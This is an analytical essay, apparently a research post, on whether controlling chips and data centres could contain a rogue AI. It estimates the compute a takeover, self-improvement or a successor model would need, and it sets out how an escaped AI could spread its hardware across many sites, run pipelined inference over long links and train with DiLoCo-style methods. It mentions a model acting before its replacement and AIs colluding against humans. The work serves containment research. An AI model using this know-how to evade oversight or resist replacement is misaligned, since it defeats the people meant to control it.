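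Yudkowsky's way round this is for the AI to make each GPU-equivalent do far more. He thinks the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation, partly because it has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before that stretch can fire again. If molecular machines let the AI build hardware a million times more efficient, 100,000 GPU-equivalents and a 100-megawatt power station would be enough.

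Cannell denies that so large an improvement is possible. He estimates that the brain's synapses perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. A millionfold improvement would leave roughly one electronvolt per operation, which he considers too little for conventional hardware to do the same operation reliably. Computers that avoid this limit are conceivable, but he expects them to be very large or to need exotic materials. He also thinks living cells are molecular machines already near the physical optimum, with no better version for an AI to invent.

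The commenter habryka replied that none of this prevents a superintelligence, because it could build "a brain the size of a factory". Humans spend little of their energy on their brains, and one power station would supply an AI with far more than any person has. Another commenter added that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet carries passengers and flies much faster. These are good answers to Cannell's claim about efficiency, but habryka's also concedes a lot to anyone who hopes to contain an AI by controlling hardware, since a factory-sized brain is a very large data centre.

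The ten billion is the weakest number in Cannell's calculation. He chose it because the AI would face a whole civilisation, including its computers and its other AIs. A critic thought it at least 100,000 times too high, and said that even ten million people's worth of thought would probably be enough. Many people drive lorries or stack shelves rather than do research, and researchers lose much of their effort to poor coordination. Cannell himself said that taking over the world would probably take less intelligence than inventing an entirely new kind of computing hardware. He thought inventing that hardware would require about as much intellectual work as has gone into today's chip factories.

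Dividing by 100,000 leaves 100,000 brains. At Cannell's ten GPUs per brain, they would need a million GPUs. At 10 to 30 copies per chip, as in the example above, they would need about 3,300 to 10,000 chips. Even ten million brains would fit on 330,000 to a million chips. The largest AI companies could obtain that many, but an escaped AI using them would be extremely conspicuous. Under these assumptions, the case for containment holds only if the number of brains needed is still quite high.

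### Can quality replace numbers?

Einstein's brain used about as much energy as anyone else's. One of Cannell's readers took this as evidence that better software alone could make an AI far more productive, and asked whether 1,000 Einsteins or 10,000 average scientists would contribute more to science. The reader was 90% confident that the Einsteins would contribute more in theoretical physics, but only 60% confident that they would in chemistry. Cannell vaguely agreed with both numbers.

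He still doubted that ability keeps rising far beyond the best humans. He did not believe that John von Neumann was ten times as capable as Einstein or the mathematician Terence Tao, and he thought that if a human brain could produce a much greater mind, some of the 100 billion people who have ever lived should have had one. This shows that human ability may level off, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because a designer can change things that evolution left fixed.

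Yudkowsky's favourite example of rapid improvement is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell answers that AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than any person could. Go is also so simple that a small network can master it, whereas larger networks keep getting better at predicting the real world. A reader objected that AI had become superhuman at *Dota 2*, a much more complicated video game. But a computer can play *Dota 2* millions of times, and a weapon or a factory is harder to practise on.

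Speed is another substitute for numbers, although it does not save much compute. An instance that thinks ten times as fast produces ten times as many tokens, so it uses about as much compute as ten slower ones. Speed helps when each step depends on the one before it. For example, a mathematician who thinks ten times as fast could prove in one year what would otherwise take ten, while ten mathematicians working at normal speed might not.

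*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) revives the old idea of a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team builds a new kind of AI that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within weeks or months, on very little compute. Byrnes concedes that people seldom overlook such a profitable invention for years, but notes that they took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. If such a method exists, controlling data centres would not keep a rogue AI from doing decisive research. Otherwise, to become much better than its makers, an AI may have to do the kind of research they do, which can require large experiments as well as thought.

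### Where laboratory work sets the pace

Karnofsky's scenario does not fit the first premise well, because it depends little on new research. His AIs win mainly by being a very large, skilled and coordinated workforce that can make money, recruit human allies and break into computers. They also develop weapons, but the plan does not depend on any particular discovery. They would still need a great deal of compute, because each worker occupies part of a chip. So a rogue AI may need data centres for labour even where the first premise does not hold.

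Thinking can speed up hacking more than any other activity, because an AI can test an idea against a copy of the software in seconds, without a laboratory. Hacking probably requires discoveries, but these are flaws in existing programs, which people find all the time. It is doubtful that hacking could ever produce a decisive advantage unless the AI could hold on to what it had seized.

New weapons and new methods of manufacture are different, because somebody has to build and test them. Amodei says his geniuses may be limited by "the response time of the physical world". Suppose a project would take people ten years, with seven years of thinking and three of experiments and construction. AIs that thought 100 times as fast would finish the thinking in less than a month, but the project would still take a little over three years. A thousand times more compute would shorten it by less than a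 month.

Limiting such an AI's compute would not slow the project much either. If the AI had a tenth of the chips and its thinking took ten times as long, the thinking would take about eight months and the whole project would take 3.7 years. Where laboratory work takes most of the time, the research needs less compute than is assumed in the argument, and control of data centres would not delay it for long.

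The same delay gives defenders other opportunities. An AI needs equipment and materials to conduct experiments, and robots or people to handle them, so suppliers or neighbours may notice. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on plants that produced material for the bombs, and harder thinking by its scientists would not have removed the need for those plants. Amodei considers the lack of a body the best counterargument to his fear of an AI takeover, but he expects the AIs to take control of existing robots or design new ones. He also notes that people already do a lot for others they have never met.

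Cannell notes that new GPUs have a lead time of months or years, so an AI that designed a much better chip would have to rely on existing chips until a factory could make it. This would hinder a takeover within days, but would matter much less to an AI willing to wait five years.

More thought can partly replace experiments. An AI might choose its tests better, run several at once, or simulate some of them. Nobody knows how much this would help with a technology that does not exist yet. Simulation also uses compute, so an AI that used it to avoid laboratory work might come to depend on data centres.

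### Whether the defenders' compute matters

In the example above, a rogue AI with 1,000 chips could run 10,000 to 30,000 copies of itself. A defender with 100,000 chips could run a hundred times as many copies of the same model, and would probably have a better model. The number of copies the rogue AI needs for a decisive advantage therefore depends on how many AIs are working against it.

Byrnes, by contrast, argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that the power to destroy is "mainly an absolute capabilities metric", regardless of any AI the defenders own but fail to use. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) gives reasons to expect defenders to fail in many scenarios. Attack may be much easier than defence, people may not trust even a well-behaved AI with the powers it would need, and the defenders' resources are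 limited.

Other writers give further reasons. In a reply to *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, a reader argues that defenders would have to counter every dangerous technology in time, so each new one is another chance to fail. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out that people need breathable air and an AI does not, so an AI could attack something it had no need to protect. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has suggested that good AIs would defeat rogue ones, but *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* notes that the good AIs' owners would have to obey the law, which might stop those AIs from taking the action needed.

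These are strong arguments that a weaker AI could do terrible damage, but they do not show that it could gain a decisive advantage. For that, it would have to survive the response and keep its hardware running afterwards, which would take electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips. Cannell thinks that even a hostile AI would want to keep people alive for a long time, because they are efficient general-purpose workers. If an AI destroyed the economy before it could replace those workers, it would cut off its own electricity.

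Having more copies also helps in most of the contests a takeover would involve. Defenders with a hundred times as many copies could search for flaws in their own software before the rogue AI found them, and could study any new weapon once they knew of it. Competitors have usually been able to copy one another's technology eventually. Byrnes is right that none of this helps if the defenders' chips are busy with ordinary commercial work when the attack comes, but his argument requires them to stay busy with it throughout a long campaign. It is therefore much stronger for a sudden catastrophe than for a lasting takeover.

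The earliest rogue AIs may act before they are a match for humanity. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that a model which expects its developer to replace it within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success.

All of this assumes that the defenders' AIs remain on their side. Karnofsky rejects the idea of a balance of power between AIs because that assumption could fail. He argues that if most AIs had goals that conflicted with human ones and were willing to cooperate with each other, the relevant comparison would be between all AIs and all humans. The defenders' 100,000 chips would then be running one to three million more copies for the other side.

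## Whether AI research needs large experiments as well as thought

A rogue AI that is short of chips could have its copies do AI research to reduce the number it needs. Software that let each chip run twice as many copies would be as useful as doubling the number of chips. If the copies could find such improvements by thinking alone, a cluster too small to attract attention might eventually do the work of a large one, and a shortage of chips would only delay the AI.

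AI researchers usually need experiments as well as thought to find improvements. They have more ideas than they can use, and they need computing power to test which ones work. The protection a chip shortage gives therefore depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is the percentage by which a laboratory would increase its compute per researcher to get the same results for the least money. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because extra left shoes can't replace right ones, even when right ones are expensive.

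Two inputs are complements if their elasticity of substitution is below 1, which means that a fixed supply of one limits output however much there is of the other. If the elasticity is above 1, they are substitutes and there is no such limit.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, to AI research. If experiment compute C and research labour L have equal weights, it becomes:

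output = (½Cᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/elasticity

When C and L are both 1, output is 1. If labour (L) rises to 1,000 while C stays at 1, the new output depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, p is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.0005), or about 2. With an elasticity of 2, p is ½ and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 31.6)², or about 266.

| Elasticity | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
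|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 266 | None |

So a thousand times as many researchers could be worth almost nothing or a great deal, and fairly small differences in the elasticity matter.

### A shortage of chips cuts both inputs

That example leaves out where the extra labour comes from. An AI's labour runs on chips, so a rogue AI that lacks chips for experiments also lacks chips for thinking. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers rises with inference compute and algorithm quality. A laboratory also has human staff, but an escaped AI would have few or none.

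If both inputs fall to a hundredth, the formula gives a hundredth of the output at every elasticity. An AI with 1,000 chips would therefore do a hundredth of the research of a laboratory with 100,000, assuming that the two had equally good software and divided their chips in the same way. Its progress might fall by less, because researchers who work in parallel often duplicate one another's efforts. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their equation for progress:

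speed of improvement = constant × (algorithm quality)^φ × (research output)^λ

The exponent λ is at most 1. If it were ½, a hundredth of the research would still give a tenth of the speed. The exponent φ is above 1 if improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better, and below 1 if they get harder.

Better algorithms let the same chips run more researchers, who may find still better algorithms. Labour then grows while experiment compute stays the same, as in the table. With an elasticity above 1, progress can keep accelerating if φ and λ add up to more than 1, which earlier research found possible, on mixed evidence. With an elasticity below 1, the lack of experiments stops the acceleration unless φ alone exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could produce ever faster progress without help from AI.

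The AI could move chips from thinking to experiments as its copies came to need less computing power, but the gain would be limited. Suppose it has 1,000 H100s and at first splits them evenly between the two. At 10 to 30 copies per chip, it has 5,000 to 15,000 researchers. The other 500 chips, running at full speed, would take ten months to complete one experiment 1% the size of a leading 2026 training run, or one month for an experiment 0.1% the size. Even if the copies came to need almost no chips, the AI could only double the computing power it uses for experiments.

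*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a later economic model of AI doing AI research, omits experiment bottlenecks and leaves the allocation of compute among its uses to future research, so it does not settle how an AI should make this division.

### What laboratories buy

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies had bought. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year.

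The result was 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models had grown so quickly that an experiment near their size had become more expensive relative to a researcher, even though each operation had become cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements such as left and right shoes.

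Neither number is very reliable. Headcounts include people who do no research, and some wage figures come from job advertisements. The biggest problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, that assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed.

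Later work suggests that a third is much too low. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, separate the run that produces a released model from other research and development (R&D), such as experiments, generating training data and training models that are never released. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so its other R&D compute cost about nine times as much. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. If Whitfill and Wu's ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, their estimates would still hold, but nobody knows whether it was.

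Which version fits better also depends on what the AI is trying to do. A company trying to build the world's best model has to test ideas at ever larger scales. A rogue AI trying to run its existing abilities on fewer chips does not have to do this, so the version with raw compute seems more suitable. For an AI trying to overtake the laboratories, the version with near-frontier experiments would be a closer fit.

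Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in a year. That would rent about 8,000 H100s around the clock at $2 an hour each, the middle of the range they consider. OpenAI's $5 billion would rent about 285,000. MiniMax was behind the leaders and could learn from them. Anthropic accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. A rogue AI could imitate others in the same way, and might also know its developer's unpublished methods. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend less on experiments because they can learn from leaders. MiniMax's share fits that expectation but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle whether it is right.

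Spending shows what companies choose when they have plenty of compute, not how much they need. A company that spends its money well will buy experiments until another dollar spent on them is no more useful than another dollar spent on labour. From this we can estimate roughly how much a 1% cut in experiments would slow its research, but not how much a 99% cut would.

### The case that thought can replace experiments

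Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought describes as a rough research note, gives the fullest argument that a lack of experiments would not hold an AI back for long. It starts from estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital in the wider economy. These range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit any speed-up of AI research to between twofold and a hundredfold. For example, an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing implies a ceiling of six times the current pace.

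Forethought thinks factories are a poor guide to AI research. The estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an AI that ran ever more copies might change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. In a forthcoming survey cited in the note, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher became as good as the best at the company.

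Another argument is that experiments come to need less compute as algorithms improve. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that these do not need less compute if the frontier keeps moving. But over the previous decade training runs had grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress had not slowed.

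This is good evidence against the claim that research needs a fixed number of near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence that a rogue AI could do its research on a fixed set of chips, because total experiment compute and the number of researchers both grew enormously over the same decade.

Forethought also points out that an AI needs only one successful route to improvement, so running out of compute for one would not matter if another remained open. The AI might extrapolate from very small experiments, stop unpromising ones early, generate better training data or write better software around the model. Forethought concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, which would mean that a shortage of compute slowed progress only after labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. It gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could make training at least 100,000 times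 more efficient in under a year. In a later forecast, Davidson and Houlden thought it about 60% likely that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten.

Both forecasts are about a company that automates its research and keeps all its hardware. A rogue AI with a hundredth of the chips would begin with far fewer researchers and experiments, so it would be less likely to achieve the same result.

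### How much compute past discoveries took

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much computing power was used to develop 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. All were used in DeepSeek-V3 or Meta's Llama 3, two leading open models, or in the earlier models on which these were based. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

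Many of the innovations took very little computation. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. A single H100 at full speed could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method of spreading training over many GPUs, used hardware equivalent to 50 H100s.

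Barnett then simulated legal limits by counting how many innovations they would have ruled out. One limit capped a project's operations at the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and another capped its hardware at eight H100s. Each would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that "only very tight restrictions would dramatically slow algorithmic progress", and recommends combining compute caps with other measures.

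Holding the weights of Kimi K3 takes 18 H100s, more than the cap of eight. A rogue AI of that size would exceed the cap just by running, but it would need further chips for experiments.

Barnett's study makes AI research look as if it needs less compute than it does, because it omits two kinds of experiment. Barnett counts the experiments in the published paper but not the failures that came before, and Denain and Wu's figures suggest that preparatory work can use most of the compute. He also leaves out many of the later, larger tests that showed whether an innovation still worked at scale. But the researchers who made the discoveries had no reason to save compute. With less of it, they might have used smaller models and stopped bad experiments sooner, so Barnett's totals are not the minimum that the discoveries required.

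Barnett also did not estimate how much each innovation contributed, so losing half of them would not necessarily mean losing half the progress. The transformer, which could have been developed under both caps, probably contributed more than most of the others put together.

Discoveries that need little compute may be running out. Among innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, the number of operations needed to develop them grew about 2.5-fold each year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s and about 10²⁴ FLOP, or 12 days of that hardware running at full speed. A rogue AI with 1,000 chips could run such a project occasionally, but it could not run dozens at once and keep the one that worked, as a large laboratory can.

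### Choosing better experiments

Better judgement can save compute, since a researcher who picks the right experiment first does not have to run the others. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much compute this saves on eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI under test proposes an experiment, a separate AI writes the code and runs it on one H100, and the first AI studies the results and proposes another. This continues until the AI has used 40 hours of GPU time. *TasteVal* compared each AI with the best attempt by a human expert on the same problem.

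On average, the experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much GPU time as Claude Opus 5.5 to get an equally good result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An expert could match the final result of OpenAI's o1, which came out in December 2024, with about 7% of the GPU time o1 used. On these figures, less than two years of improvement in AI judgement had roughly the same effect as a 33-fold increase in time on the same chip.

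That is good evidence that thought can replace experiments in small, well-defined projects. Larger projects may be different. The problems in the test have quick and accurate scores, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They also measured time on the same hardware. A cluster half the size might not do as well in twice the time, because the experiment might not fit on it.

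None of the 540 classified submissions contained a component new to the literature. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. This is little evidence about whether AI can match people, because the human experts in the test did not invent anything either. But the measured savings came from using existing ideas well, so a rogue AI that needed a new kind of algorithm might not achieve them.

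More reasoning also takes more compute. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments were running. Its experiments became an estimated 38% more efficient, though the uncertainty range included no gain, and the total cost of a run rose by 53%. A company with plenty of inference compute might accept that trade, but an AI that had to run both the extra reasoning and the experiments on the same few chips might end up worse off.

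Compute does not help much when judgement is poor. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an AI agent repeated eight research projects on H100s instead of older, slower GPUs, and an automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper attributes this to badly designed experiments. This does not show that experiments are unimportant, because if thought and experiments are complements, whichever is scarcer limits the research, and this agent lacked good judgement. A much cleverer AI on a small cluster could instead be limited by the experiments it was able to run.

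### Whether the improvements feed themselves

A rogue AI would gain most if each improvement made the next one come sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would happen. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

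- the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more research effort
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capability index
- the number of points gained for a given proportional improvement in algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues put the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. The second must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each point of capability must raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimate that the actual rise has been about 9%. Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, which works out to compound growth of about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about nine times as productive.

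The estimate leans towards acceleration because it takes the engineers' answers at face value, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true gain was very likely smaller. But it may lean the other way in its choice of the first number, for which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. The threshold falls to about 13% at 1.2 and about 8% at 1.9, slightly below the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

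An AI that fell short of the threshold could still improve itself, but each gain would do less to speed up the next, and progress would slow. It might also make rapid progress on one part of its software and then stall. Suppose two processes each take half of the compute for a job. If the AI improves one until it needs almost no compute, the job still takes about half as much as before, and only work on the other process can reduce that much further.

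AI companies' own measures suggest that AI already does a large share of their research. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that the share of R&D work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. In an Anthropic comparison, its model Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

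All these figures are self-reported by companies that sell AI and so have some interest in showing that it is useful. These companies also have abundant compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, enough to rent nearly 3 million H100s all year at $2 an hour, though some of that compute serves customers. The hundredfold rise at OpenAI shows that AI labour can use a fast-growing share of a laboratory's chips. No company has published a measure of how well its AI does research with only a thousand chips.

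Chan and colleagues, who include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They say that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can already use very small models to predict some results at large scale, and might get better at it.

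### Better software, fine-tuning and a successor

An AI can improve itself without building a replacement. The method that needs the least compute is to change the software around the model, such as the instructions it receives, the tools it can use, or the program that assigns its copies to chips. The weights stay the same, so the AI needs compute only to write and test the changes. Jaffe and Sherburn cut the cost of running their AI researcher to about a fifth with a small change that avoided processing the same text repeatedly, and its results did not get worse.

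A rogue AI would probably do well at this kind of work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, and give more efficient inference as an example. But they warn that some of these gains have low limits. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further and changes its weights. The compute it needs can vary widely. Some of the TasteVal problems involve fine-tuning a model on one H100 within 40 hours, whereas Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI turned GPT-4o into its early reasoning models with 1 to 30% of the compute that had trained GPT-4o. The table applies the same range to a leading model of 2026.

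| Job | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning GPT-4o for reasoning | 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1 day to 6 months |
| Training GPT-4o | 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 to 19 months |
| Fine-tuning a leading model of 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 5 months to 12 years |
| Training a leading model of 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 41 years |

The real times would be longer. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35% of full speed in ordinary training, and less in the trial-and-error training that produces reasoning models. An AI with 1,000 chips could therefore make modest changes by fine-tuning, but thoroughly overhauling a frontier model could take it years.

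A cluster of that size is too small to train a frontier successor from scratch. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, work that would take 1,000 H100s 10 to 45 years. Developing a model also takes compute for experiments beyond the final training run. GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's development as a whole probably took more, because OpenAI was using more compute for experiments.

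Each year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and a rogue AI might find some that nobody else has. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones, so an AI with a small cluster might benefit less. It could also avoid training a model from scratch by fine-tuning the next good open-weight model, but its progress would then depend on the laboratories that release such models.

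A smaller successor would be easier to train. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, the final training runs for all the models MiniMax released in 2025 would have occupied 1,000 H100s for a little under two years. Such a model would be less capable than an AI that had escaped from a leading laboratory, but it might be worth having if it could do most of the same work on far fewer chips.

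## Whether the work can be split among many sites

A rogue AI could make a thousand H100s much harder to find by putting a hundred in each of ten buildings. How much performance it would lose depends on how much data the chips have to exchange, because a link between cities carries far less data than the cables inside a data centre. Copies of the AI working on separate tasks exchange very little, machines that run one copy together exchange more, and machines that train a model together exchange the most.

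### Separate copies on separate tasks

Copies can cooperate by sending each other text, which needs little bandwidth. A token is about four bytes. In the earlier example, one H100 runs 10 to 30 copies that each write 50 tokens a second, so a room of 100 chips holds up to 3,000 copies, which together write about 5 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits a second as a typical household upload speed, so the room's entire output would use about a twelfth of one home's upload capacity.

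When copies of a model coordinate, reading messages takes more resources than sending them. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. If ten copies read everything the others wrote, each would read nine tokens for every one it wrote, so they would have to rely on summaries. A copy that writes 4.3 million tokens a day could read a daily 500-token report from each of 1,000 other copies and add only about 12% to its work. The added work is the same whether the other copies are in the next rack or on another continent.

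Copies of a model need slightly less computation to share a memory if they run at a single site. When a model reads a document, it produces intermediate results that other copies on the same chips can reuse. These results are much larger than the text, so a distant site would normally receive the text and process it again. For a model with 10¹¹ active parameters, reading a million-token archive takes at least 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 200 seconds on one H100 at full speed. Even if a hundred sites each did this, the extra computation would be negligible.

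New weights are harder to share. If the AI fine-tunes itself, every site needs the new version, and weights the size of Kimi K3's (1.4 TB) take about three hours to send over a 1 gigabit-per-second link. The copies can keep working with the old weights while the new ones arrive, so an AI that changed its weights once a week would lose almost no working time.

### One copy across several machines

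Some ways of dividing a large model among machines require very fast links, but pipeline inference does not. The LessWrong commenter who in 2023 proposed tracking clusters wrongly assumed that only a cluster with such links could run a large model.

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. In a pipeline, the first machine holds the first few layers, the second holds the next few, and so on. Each machine runs its layers, then sends the next machine a single list of numbers representing the result so far. The last machine produces a new token and sends it back to the first, and the process repeats.

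In a later forum discussion about AIs that copy themselves, one participant estimated how well this would work for a model with 10 trillion parameters, spread over 20 machines of eight H100s each. The model uses a quarter of its parameters for each token, and the machines are joined by links of 1 GB a second, which is fast for an internet connection but ordinary for a data centre. The estimate runs as follows:

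- The list for each token has 32,768 numbers of one byte each, or about 32 kB.
- A link of 1 GB a second can carry at most 30,000 such lists a second. Allowing for imperfect use of the link, the estimate halves this to 15,000.
- Each token needs 2 × 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP, so each of the 20 machines does 2.5 × 10¹¹.
- At 15,000 tokens a second, each machine performs 3.75 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

Eight H100s can perform about 16 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on one-byte numbers, twice their speed on two-byte numbers. The link therefore limits the chips to a little under a quarter of their capacity. The participant called this borderline and said it would probably work, but not obviously.

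A quarter of full speed is a reasonable result, since chips running language models often reach only 10 to 30% anyway. But the estimate depends heavily on the model and the link. Kimi K3 uses only about one parameter in 27 for each token. If the 10-trillion-parameter model used the same fraction and still sent 32 kB per token, the chips would do far less arithmetic for the same amount of data, and the link would limit them to 3 or 4% of capacity. Over household connections of 60 megabits a second, the 160 chips together could produce no more than about 230 tokens a second, enough for four or five copies at the usual speed.

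Distance also slows each copy down. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through an optical fibre. If each machine is 2,000 km from the next, a token spends 200 milliseconds travelling round the 20-machine pipeline. A copy can't start on a token until it has the previous one, so it can write at most five tokens a second, half the rate that Davidson treats as one person's output. The pipeline can still produce 15,000 tokens a second by running 3,000 copies at once. The weights would leave 2.8 TB of the machines' memory free, or a little under 1 GB for each copy, which would limit how much text each could work with at a time.

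Larger models suit pipelines better in one respect. Epoch AI explains that doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that passes between machines but quadruples the arithmetic, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Prime Intellect, a start-up that pools computers in different places, has already run a pipeline over the internet in SYNTHETIC-2, a project to generate training data.

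A rogue AI would rarely need to split a copy in this way. A model like Kimi K3 fits on three machines, which can sit in one room, connected by ordinary data-centre cables. Long-distance pipelines would matter only for a much larger model, or for an AI that could get only one machine at each site.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Training changes the model's weights, and all the machines have to make the same changes. A common method gives each group of machines a full copy of the model and a different part of the training text. Each group processes a batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight. The groups average their gradients, all make the same change, and move on to the next batch. Each round is called a step, and Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 steps. If the groups stopped averaging, their copies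 would gradually become different models.

The gradient is about as big as the model, and sites have to exchange it at every step. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, each number in the gradient takes two bytes, and a step takes 10 seconds of computing. The gradient is then 200 GB, or 1,600 gigabits, and a link of 1 gigabit a second needs 1,600 seconds to send it.

| When the sites synchronise | Computing | Sending | Share of time spent computing |
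|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 10 s | 1,600 s | 0.6% |
| After 30 steps | 300 s | 1,600 s | 16% |
| After 500 steps | 5,000 s | 1,600 s | 76% |
| After 500 steps, with updates a quarter the size | 5,000 s | 400 s | 93% |

Synchronising after every step, as is ordinarily done, makes training about 160 times slower, while synchronising after every 500 steps adds about a third to the time. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 by the ordinary method over a household connection would take 5,000 years.

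### DiLoCo and its successors

Simply averaging the weights every 500 steps gives poor results, because by then the copies have moved in different directions. DiLoCo, a method published in 2023 whose name is short for "distributed low-communication", combines them more carefully. Each site trains alone for a few hundred steps and then subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with. The sites average these differences:

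average difference = (1/M) × sum over M sites of (old shared weights − site's new weights)

A second optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes) then treats this average as one large gradient. It updates the shared weights with momentum, so each update also includes part of the change from earlier rounds. Every site continues training from the updated weights. In the original experiments, sites trained for up to 500 steps between rounds with only a small loss of quality.

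Later versions of DiLoCo send less data. Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and sends one fragment at a time while training continues, so the chips hardly have to wait. It also rounds each number it sends to four bits. Epoch AI estimates that the total reduction in bandwidth is about a hundredfold.

The loss of quality grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 100 sites would need about 2.5 times as much compute as one, and 10,000 sites about six times as much, though both figures are extrapolated far beyond eight sites.

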